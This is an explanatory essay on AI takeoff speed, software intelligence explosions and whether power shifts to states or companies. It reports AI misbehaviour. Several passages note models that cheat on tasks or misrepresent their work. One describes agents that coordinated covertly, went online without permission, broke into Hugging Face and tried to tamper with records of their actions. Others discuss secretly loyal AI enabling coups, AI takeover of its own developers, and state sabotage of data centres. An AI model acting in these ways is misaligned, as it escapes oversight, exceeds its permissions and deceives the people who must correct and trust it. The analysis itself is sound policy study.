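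An AI that could learn a job as a new employee does would also require less reorganisation. A factory owner in 1900 had to rebuild around the electric motor because it could not adapt itself to the existing machines. Strong AGI, as both sides define it in Asterisk, could adapt itself to existing office work in roughly this way. A company might then put off adopting mediocre AI for ten years but adopt an excellent system within weeks. The weaker systems would have had little time to strengthen anybody, and Kokotajlo's worry would be justified even though the company eventually adopted AI very quickly.

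Other delays come from outside the AI. A more intelligent system cannot by itself shorten the five years of patient follow-up in a drug trial, and it cannot stop the other side in a lawsuit from using the same system. It may help design a chip factory or a power station, but people or robots still have to build it. The AI Futures Project accepts that factories present more barriers than offices but doubts that those barriers are insurmountable.

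It is less clear how much law and regulation would delay AI's effects. The AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligent AI could influence officials to relax regulations, while Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the limits on an AI's power should lie outside the system so that it can't remove them. Governments may also relax rules on their own if a neighbouring country's economy starts growing at 20% a year. But if most of the benefits arrive only with the strongest systems, governments would not see that growth until after the best time to prepare had passed.

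## Slow progress followed by a sudden jump, and whether a late opportunity appears

The delays that slow AI adoption in hospitals and ministries mostly don't apply inside AI companies, so AI research could speed up dramatically while the rest of the economy is still learning to use chatbots. If so, years of gradual change could end in a rapid final stage, and a clean moment for decisive action might appear near the end after none had appeared earlier.

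*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The 22 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies where it might happen. They think the evidence is preliminary and sometimes mixed, but strong enough for governments to start preparing now.

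### Three routes to a rapid final stage

AI might automate AI research before most other work. This research happens mainly on computers and often has clear measures of success, and the companies that do it have better data about their own methods than anyone else. They also have a strong motive, since faster research would put them ahead of their competitors. If they develop a better AI, they can use it in their own research almost immediately.

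AI systems could do the work of millions of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for large errors. The leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than current systems do.

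A jump could also come from removing the last human bottleneck. If people still do a tenth of a research project at their usual speed, the project can't go more than ten times as fast as before until AI can do their share too.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit within AI training. Suppose two necessary processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper but can't improve the other. The total cost falls only by about half. If a later AI makes the other process ten times cheaper, the total falls to about a ninth of its new level. The smaller improvement therefore reduces the total by a much larger factor.

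The jump will be small if AI takes over the remaining human work a little at a time. Once people contribute only a few seconds of work to each breakthrough, as in the scenario from *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, removing them changes very little. The jump will be large only if people are still slowing research substantially when an AI that can replace them arrives. This might happen if the remaining tasks all depend on one ability, such as judging which research ideas are worth pursuing.

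Somebody might also find a new method. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), argues that large language models, the type of AI behind current chatbots, will never become superintelligent. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of learning algorithm, more like the one in the human brain. Like Yudkowsky, he points out that one basic brain design can learn almost any subject, and he adds that this design has to fit in a fairly small genome. So he thinks there must be a relatively simple method that nobody has found yet.

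Byrnes guesses that somebody could use this method to train a human-level AI on roughly one gaming graphics card. He also guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. By his account, the same step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*. He thinks the new AI would go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent before anyone had deployed it, even inside the laboratory that made it. The takeoff would be sudden even if the AI never improved its own design.

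The obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. Byrnes admits that breakthroughs of this kind are rare when there is so much money to be made, but points out that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases. The million-dollar prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, also remains unclaimed.

The human brain is good evidence that a better method exists, but much weaker evidence that anybody will find it soon, since neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without working out how it learns. Byrnes thinks AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away. His figures for computing power and research time depend largely on his views about how the brain works, and other researchers disagree about even what the basic layers of the cortex do.

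### The mathematics of a software intelligence explosion

Suppose AI systems do all AI research and nobody adds any hardware. Each software improvement lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, but the next improvement takes more work because the easiest ones have already been made. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

Economists compare these effects using a number called r, which is how many times software doubles in quality when the total research input doubles. If r is 2, doubling the research done so far produces two doublings of software. More generally, each doubling of software requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. But after each doubling, the same chips can also do twice as much research per month. If there are no diminishing returns to having many researchers work in parallel, each doubling takes

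2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. When r is 2, for example, each doubling requires about 1.41 times as much research, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes about 0.71 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months | about 15 months |
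| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 months | 10.9 months | 14.6 months | about 40 months |

When AI systems do all the research, software progress accelerates if r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, software keeps doubling at a steady rate. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. So fully automating AI research does not guarantee an explosion.

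Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied three areas of AI research and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Using these values, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it.

The estimates of r are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the range that Ho and Whitfill consider 90% likely includes values well below 1, at which progress would slow down. They had to measure research effort by counting people who had published papers, and they used data from years when computing power was also growing quickly. Some of the gains they attribute to research may have come from the extra computing power, which would make their estimates too high. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low.

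The year-and-a-half calculation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. This assumption is unusual, because researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. Without it, the simpler formula above gives about 23 months for the same r, which is still fast but leaves others several more months to respond.

When r is above 1, the equation also implies infinitely good software after a finite time, which is about 20 months if r = 2 and the first doubling takes six months. In reality, software will eventually approach physical limits, and r will fall below 1.

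*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that the equation is misleading well before those limits. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI has to finish designing or training its successor before the successor can help. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations can fit in a year, so software can't become infinitely good by any particular date, no matter how much each generation improves.

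Progress can still be faster than exponential, because each generation may improve by a larger factor than the last. According to Chan and colleagues, the longest training runs now take three months or more. If every generation took three months, a company would get four new systems a year, and each of the later ones might be a huge advance on the one before. An acceleration that is smooth in the equation could then look like a series of jumps in practice. Ord warns that with larger jumps, society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by AI of intermediate power.

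Companies can shorten the generation time by improving a model after its main training instead of training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far companies could take this.

### Whether computing power would limit progress

A more serious objection to the model is that AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for other work, mostly experiments. A million AI researchers could come up with a million ideas in an afternoon, but if the company can test only 1,000 of those ideas, most of the researchers will be waiting to run their experiments.

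Better software lets researchers run each experiment with less compute, but this doesn't solve the problem if they have to test ideas at nearly the scale of the largest models. Software that makes experiments twice as efficient also lets researchers train a model that is effectively twice as large, so they need larger experiments to learn anything useful about it. In that case, according to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible.

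Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in this way. Human researchers can already use very small models to predict some features of much larger ones, and AI researchers might get better at this. They might also choose their experiments more carefully, find methods that require less computing, or make some discoveries by reasoning alone. These improvements are plausible, but they depend on AI researchers finding ways around a limit that human researchers already have strong financial reasons to avoid.

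Some improvements also become valuable only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains when developers train it with a lot of computing power but relatively small gains otherwise. If most future improvements are similar, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips will run out of useful improvements. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may instead have found methods that work well at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year, and that they might find different methods if the supply of chips stopped growing.

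AI progress could still accelerate somewhat despite a shortage of chips. A company that uses AI to earn more money can buy more chips, and AI could help design better ones. But building chip factories and power stations takes years, and rivals, suppliers and governments would see the construction. A late jump is most likely to surprise everyone if software alone can produce it.

### Forecasts of the final stage

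In 2023, Davidson published a wide range of estimates for the length of takeoff, which he measured from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. His middle estimate was three years. He assumed that AGI would arrive by 2100, and he stressed that his probabilities were not robust.

| Length of takeoff | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research only | Whole economy, if AGI needs much less computing power |
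|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | about 25% | about 10% | about 40% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% | about 30% | about 70% |
| Under 10 years | about 80% | about 70% | about 90% |

Takeoff is slower in the middle column because Davidson starts counting earlier. He expected AI to be able to do 20% of AI research before it could do 20% of all cognitive work. By the time it could do 20% of all work, it would already be speeding up research, perhaps by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8.

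His model contained no sudden leap in what AI could do. He guessed that training an AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective computing power as training one to do 20% of them. Companies could achieve that increase in a few years by buying more chips, improving their software and using AI in research. In his simulations, AI's help with research shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

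These are estimates of what AI could do. Davidson thought people would probably take about ten years to deploy aligned AI across most of the economy. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it became able to disempower humanity. That would be only a few percent of world output, so AI could reach that point while many organisations had barely begun to use it.

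Davidson has since studied the last part of this process in more detail at Forethought, a research organisation. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume AI that can do all AI research, and ask how much it speeds up progress at first and how far software is from its limits. They give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

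Suppose better software accounts for half of recent AI progress and more hardware for the other half. To reach the lower threshold of three years' progress in one year with the same hardware, software would have to improve six times as fast as usual. If r is well above 1, the initial speed-up can be smaller, because progress accelerates during the year.

The 2023 and 2025 estimates measure different things, so comparing them can't show whether Davidson now expects a faster takeoff. The earlier model includes hardware growth and the years when AI does only part of the research, while the later one covers only software progress after AI can do all of the research.

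The millions of person-years of research in *AI 2027*, which Byrnes considers absurd, would not necessarily take long. If a company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, it could do five million person-years of work in three months. But the scenario needs much more than a large number of AI workers, because some of the work has to happen in sequence and a training run doesn't finish sooner when more researchers are waiting for it.

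### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

AI now does a large part of the work inside the companies that develop it. Chan and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of its AI research that its Claude models complete with only high-level human supervision. This estimate rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders should treat the exact figures with caution.

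The figures also don't show that research has become much faster. A company could let AI write nearly all its code and still spend most of its time deciding what to build and waiting for experiments. Chan and colleagues describe AI progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady. But the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert, has grown faster since 2024, doubling about every three months instead of about every seven. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects that would take a human expert several months.

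The best systems still have surprising weaknesses. They sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. If failures like these are rare but unavoidable, people will remain a bottleneck for longer than you would expect from the share of code AI writes.

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how close AI is to accelerating its own progress without extra people or hardware. They estimate that research must become at least 15% more productive for every point AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

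The threshold follows from two estimates. Doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the index. Research effort and software efficiency have historically grown at about the same rate, so research effort has to double for software to double again at the same pace. If each point makes research about 15% more productive, 4.5 points nearly double it. Progress can therefore sustain itself at about 15% per point, and it accelerates above that.

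To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave researchers no help at the start of this period, and use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said a recent model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of AI software would increase research effort by only about half, and progress would slow unless the company added more people or chips.

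Even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But the average may not reflect a recent increase. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, and the share of OpenAI's research computing used for AI coding grew 100-fold in the six months before July 2026. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI is not yet accelerating its own progress in this way, but could begin to fairly soon.

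If progress does suddenly accelerate, the acceleration may be narrow. AI can practise most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and parts of mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate in these areas first than in everything at once. It might then become extremely good at making software more efficient without becoming much better at running a company or persuading a government. It could still be very dangerous to other people's computers.

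### What a late opportunity would require

A rapid final stage gives one actor an opportunity for decisive action only if it begins in one place, moves faster than others can copy it, and nobody stops it. The leader also has to recognise the opportunity and have an AI it can trust. A company could be at the centre of an intelligence explosion without meeting all of these conditions.

Where the explosion begins depends partly on its cause. If it begins when AI becomes good enough to replace human researchers, the company that gets there first might be only a few weeks or months ahead. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all report using AI in most of their technical work, so several companies are approaching that threshold at once. The explosion is more likely to begin in one place if it comes from an unexpected discovery by a small team.

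The leader then has to pull away faster than others can copy it. If two companies go through the same process six months apart, and r is 2, the leader's software is twice as good as its rival's when the rival starts, but about 12 times as good a year later. If r is 1, it is still only twice as good after that year. An explosion can therefore make a small lead in time far more valuable, but only while progress keeps accelerating and nobody steals a copy of the AI.

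Other companies and governments also have to leave the leader alone. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who foresaw this might threaten or carry out a first strike. But rivals would have to notice in time, and a company can automate much of its research without anyone outside knowing. Chan and colleagues say governments should require companies to report on this automation, and should consider placing independent auditors inside them. These measures would make it harder for one company to gain a decisive advantage in secret.

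The leader might not recognise the opportunity. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process and then stops making progress. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, research can at most double its speed on that chip. For a few weeks, a growth spurt could look the same as the beginning of an intelligence explosion. A company that revealed its intentions during a growth spurt would lose the advantage of surprise for nothing, but if it waited for certainty, it could miss a real opportunity.

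Trust may be the hardest condition to meet. In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of hacking tests and told them to work separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. A company planning a pivotal act would have to give a far more capable system much more freedom than these agents were given, and be confident that it would do only what the company wanted.

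An intelligence explosion makes that confidence harder to justify. As people do less of the research, they understand less of it, and an AI with the wrong goals could pass them on to its successors. Checking an AI's goals also takes time, and when progress is ten times as fast as today, the leader loses as much progress in a four-week pause as it would in about nine months now. A leader could move many of its AI researchers from capability to safety, but it would first need to know it could rely on their answers. If it pauses to check, a reckless rival could overtake it, but if it acts without checking, its AI might turn a decisive act into something the leader didn't intend.

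### Three versions of the jump

Byrnes describes the jump that would meet the least resistance, in which a small team makes an obscure method work and superintelligence emerges into a world that is "utterly unprepared". Nobody would have used earlier versions of the AI to improve their defences, because none were useful. Rivals would have little time to copy the AI and no reason to stop a project that seemed unimportant.

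But the team would have little time to understand the AI, let alone learn to trust it. Byrnes expects the AI to gain the decisive strategic advantage itself and use it against everyone, including the team. Even if the team controlled the AI, destroying the large data centres would not end the danger. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of people and organisations could eventually train such an AI on ordinary hardware, so a pivotal act would have to stop all of them.

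A jump would be harder to exploit in a world that already has strong AI. Suppose one company's AI research suddenly accelerates in 2030, after banks, armies and software companies have spent several years using AI to find and repair weaknesses in their systems. The company has to defeat defenders whose AI is about as good as its own was a few months earlier. It also has the same factories, robots and power stations as before, because only its software has improved.

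Such a company would have the best chance in areas where it could act through computers alone, especially against organisations that are slow to install security updates. Biology might favour an attacker even more, because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. So the strong AI that the world already had would protect it much better against some attacks than others. It might stop a company from safely disabling its rivals' chips but not stop a less scrupulous actor from causing a catastrophe.

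The jump could also happen in several laboratories at once. If three companies automated their research within the same few weeks, none could assume that it was the only one able to act. Each might fear that another would move first, which would give it a reason to act before it was ready. They would also have a strong reason to agree on limits, if each could verify that the others were keeping to them.

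Even a small difference in timing could matter by the end, though. When progress is ten times as fast as today, a company two weeks ahead has a lead worth about five months at the present pace. Leading developers are separated by similar gaps now, and none has been able to use its lead to dominate the others. For two weeks to give a company a decisive advantage, progress would probably have to be much faster still, or the company would have to be ahead in a field, such as hacking, where a modest lead is enough.

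The evidence from 2026 makes a jump in an unchanged world look less likely than the other two possibilities, unless Byrnes is right about a new method. Several companies are automating their research at the same time, and millions of people already use their earlier systems. A company might still get a brief opportunity during the final stage, but it would probably have to act against capable opponents, using an AI it had had very little time to test.

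## How a gradual takeoff shifts power from AI companies to states

A company that tried to use its lead would have to deal with governments, including its own. A government can stop a company without having better AI, because the company's staff, data centres and bank accounts are all in countries with police and courts. But the government needs to know there is something to stop and have time to act. It might have neither in a sudden takeoff, whereas a gradual one gives officials years to use AI at work, investigate its accidents and hear from worried voters.

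States also control much of what AI developers depend on. They issue permits for data centres and power stations, decide which foreign researchers can enter the country, and can ban a company from selling a product. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A company can lobby against such measures or challenge them in court, but it usually has to obey them in the meantime.

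Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects governments to react late and then very forcefully. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he compares AI to Covid-19. In late February 2020, the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to see Broadway shows. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of a year's national output. The Manhattan Project also started slowly. Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began in December 1941.

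The United States kept its lead despite that two-year delay because no other country was close to having a bomb. In a four-year takeoff like the one Davidson forecasts, a government could waste two years and still have time to act, but a one-year takeoff would be over before it responded. So the claim that power will shift to states depends on how long the takeoff lasts as well as how smooth it is.

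### A government AI project

Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading AI companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He thought the government might deal with the companies as the Defense Department deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, without taking ownership of them.

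Aschenbrenner's main reason is security. He thinks a private company could not protect its AI's weights from a determined Chinese intelligence service, and that a stolen copy would wipe out the American lead. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes a similar argument, and claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. Aschenbrenner also thinks it would be reckless to let one chief executive command a superintelligence, because that person might be able to overthrow the government. Finally, he thinks competing companies would struggle to agree on giving up some of the lead if safety work required it.

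He presents this mainly as a forecast. He considers a government project the only sane option, but he expects officials to be "incredibly late and hamfisted" and isn't confident they would manage an intelligence explosion competently.

Events up to early December 2026 fit his forecast only partly. He expected frightening demonstrations, such as an AI hacking important systems by itself, to change minds in Washington. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was roughly this kind of demonstration, and it helped make AI safety a concern for presidents. But the companies are still competing, and the government supervises them from outside. His deadline hasn't passed, so a merger could still happen.

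The main objection to a government project is that other countries would try to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses a proposal for a Manhattan Project to build AGI, made by a commission that advises Congress on China. The paper imagines a compound in the American desert, full of chips and top researchers, with the declared aim of dominating the world. China could see the compound by satellite and attack it. It would have reason to attack whether it expected the project to succeed or the Americans to lose control of what they built. The original Manhattan Project stayed secret from most of the world, but a project that buys a large share of the world's AI chips would be very hard to hide.

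### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. The paper argues that rival states will prevent one another from racing to superintelligence, through a mechanism it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished.

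They describe the methods as a ladder of escalation. A state would begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly sabotage the project, for instance by bribing an employee to corrupt the training data or by making chips fail more often. If that wasn't enough, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply through the internet, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

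Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, because attacking a data centre is much easier than protecting it. No current defence can reliably stop hypersonic missiles from hitting one above ground. Building underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, and they could still attack the finished data centre through its employees and software.

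If Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works, no project has a clean moment for decisive action, because a rival with much worse AI can still prevent it by disabling the leader's equipment. MAIM also favours states over companies, because companies cannot threaten to bomb data centres.

But rivals have to notice the project in time. In satellite images, a data centre used to design a superintelligence looks much like one used to answer customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules. Until then, they would have states rely on espionage, which they consider easy at most AI companies. A software intelligence explosion on existing chips would be especially hard to detect in time, because the important changes could happen within months and without any new construction.

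*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that if AI projects became highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could deter them only by threatening missile strikes. This would be dangerously unstable, because a state that suspected a rival's project would have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

Secret sabotage has a further weakness as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often fail on their own, so an attacker could disguise sabotage as an ordinary failure. This lowers the risk of retaliation, but an attack won't deter a government that doesn't know it happened. The government might also blame a rival for a fault in its own cooling system. MAIM works only if states know that the threat is real and interpret accidents correctly, which is hard when neither side fully trusts the other's account.

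### What armies do with AI

Armed forces are already large customers of AI companies. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December it launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give about three million service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial chatbots. NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version of Maven, a Palantir AI system that combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets.

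None of this shows how much stronger AI has made anyone. A contract's maximum value doesn't measure what the army got for its money, and an officer with a chatbot account may use it only to edit emails. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Anthropic's Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but outsiders don't know what Claude contributed or whether it made any difference.

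Intelligence work is probably where AI can help soonest. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Luisa Rodriguez in a November 2025 interview that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. He thinks AI could search them much faster, but warns that states usually take far longer to test a new technology and rewrite their procedures than engineers take to invent it. An army may therefore have access to a capable system for years before it changes how it fights.

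The American military's reliance on private suppliers also led to a dispute. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by putting the company on a supply-chain blacklist. Anthropic could hardly have refused the Pentagon if the state had built the AI itself. But the government could punish the refusal by threatening the company's other business, and it had several other suppliers to choose from.

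### What governments did in 2026

The American government showed in June 2026 that it could take one of the world's most capable AI models off the market without a new law. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. Selected customers could also use Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards removed. Later the same week, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

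The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Its legal basis was doubtful. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over such use, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. But Anthropic had already obeyed, and a court ruling months later would not have restored the lost weeks.

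The department relaxed the order for some "trusted partners" on 26 June and lifted it on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Meanwhile, another AI developer had shown the government its next models before launch and released them first to a small group of partners at the government's request. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

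This is the clearest case of state control in 2026, but even here the government depended on companies, since another American company had told officials about the alleged weakness. Anthropic said it received only verbal evidence of the problem, and it disagreed that a narrow flaw justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The order restricted who could use the models but did not forbid Anthropic to develop better ones. It may have slowed the company's research by locking out foreign employees, but a government that wanted to stop an intelligence explosion would need to control the development of models inside the laboratory as well as access to them.

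The next major American measure relied on companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on safety standards, including independent audits and controls to stop AI from entering computer systems without permission. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, and that Trump also promised to support building data centres quickly despite opposition from people living nearby. Local permits are one of the strongest powers a government has over AI, and the president was offering to use that power in the companies' favour.

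The accord now has deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each company will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date. Companies that choose and pay their own auditors have some control over how thorough the audits are. Still, if the government reads the results, it will know more about the companies than it did in 2025, and it could later make the same standards compulsory.

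Trump also began to build institutions for this purpose. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton will lead a Super Intelligence Force, which is to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure. In November the Justice Department added its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, so these names don't mean that anyone has built a system more capable than humans at everything. Putting the head of intelligence in charge of the Force is a small step towards the world Aschenbrenner predicted, but the two bodies mostly consult and investigate, and neither runs an AI project.

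*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments in late September announcing a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. Before a meeting planned for Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he warned against illusions about their differences. Only governments could set up such a channel, but US officials can't warn Beijing about a laboratory accident unless someone in the laboratory tells them first, so the channel depends on the quality of domestic reporting.

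The European Union has the most detailed legal powers over general-purpose AI models. Under the timetable in the EU's 2024 AI Act, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must notify the Commission when they use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model, so it should learn about the largest systems without espionage.

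These powers come mostly from control over access to the European market. They don't give the Commission physical control of data centres in Texas, and the Act exempts military uses. If an American company kept its best system for its own research, as in Kokotajlo's scenario, the Commission would have little power over that system. Europe could restrict the company's other products, but this would also hurt European firms that depended on them.

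Governments have shown far more control over the sale and use of AI than over its development. They still rely heavily on AI companies to learn what the newest systems can do. A gradual takeoff gives governments time to reduce that dependence, but they have to use the time to hire experts and inspect laboratories.

### How a company or a small group could still win

States might lose this advantage if companies gain power faster than officials learn to supervise them. In an August 2026 Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo suggests that by 2028 AI companies might spend more on data centres than the United States spends on its military. An industry of that size could afford to lobby heavily, and politicians would be reluctant to harm it while it was supporting the stock market. But the government also has influence over companies. Engadget describes technology companies donating to Trump's new White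 House ballroom while they depend on him for government contracts.

Kokotajlo's greater worry is that a chief executive with obedient superintelligences could "puppet the United States government". The company could do this without defeating the army, by advising officials, running their computer systems, and finding out which of them it could persuade or blackmail. To outsiders, the same officials would still appear to be in charge. States are usually thought to have power over companies because they control law and force, but in this case that control would serve whoever controlled the state.

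Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine such takeovers in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI can do their work, this check disappears. The paper describes three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state might replace soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. A developer might make its systems secretly loyal to itself, so that they serve the government until the developer tells them to stop. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

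A gradual takeoff gives governments time to guard against these dangers. They could test AI systems for hidden loyalties before giving them to the army, buy from several suppliers, and make sure courts and legislatures have capable AI of their own. But the army could also use that time to install thousands of AI systems that nobody has tested properly. If a company had secretly made those systems loyal to itself, five years of ordinary sales might give it more influence over the state than a surprise attack could have.

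Coups are also a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. He trusts governments more than companies partly because democratic states have courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders. These checks depend on people, so the generals' refusal would no longer matter much if a government project gave the president an army and a civil service made of AI. Taking superintelligence away from a company's chief executive makes a private coup harder, but it could make a coup by the head of state easier unless several institutions have to approve important uses of it.

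### Nuclear weapons and a decisive state

Even if states take control, one of them might become the decisive actor that the gradualist argument was supposed to rule out. A leading state would have police, tax revenue and an army. Christiano doubts that a company could dominate the world, but he thinks a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. However, several of a leading state's rivals have nuclear weapons, and economic superiority doesn't eliminate them. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, yet the United States can't force Russia to give up anything it considers vital.

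A country's nuclear deterrent depends on its ability to strike back after an attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who took part in the same interview, lists three ways to remove this ability. An attacker could destroy all the enemy's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications leaders use to order a launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survives. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might make some of these possible, for instance by revealing the positions of submarines and mobile launchers. Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that AI could help but doubt that any state could be nearly certain of success.

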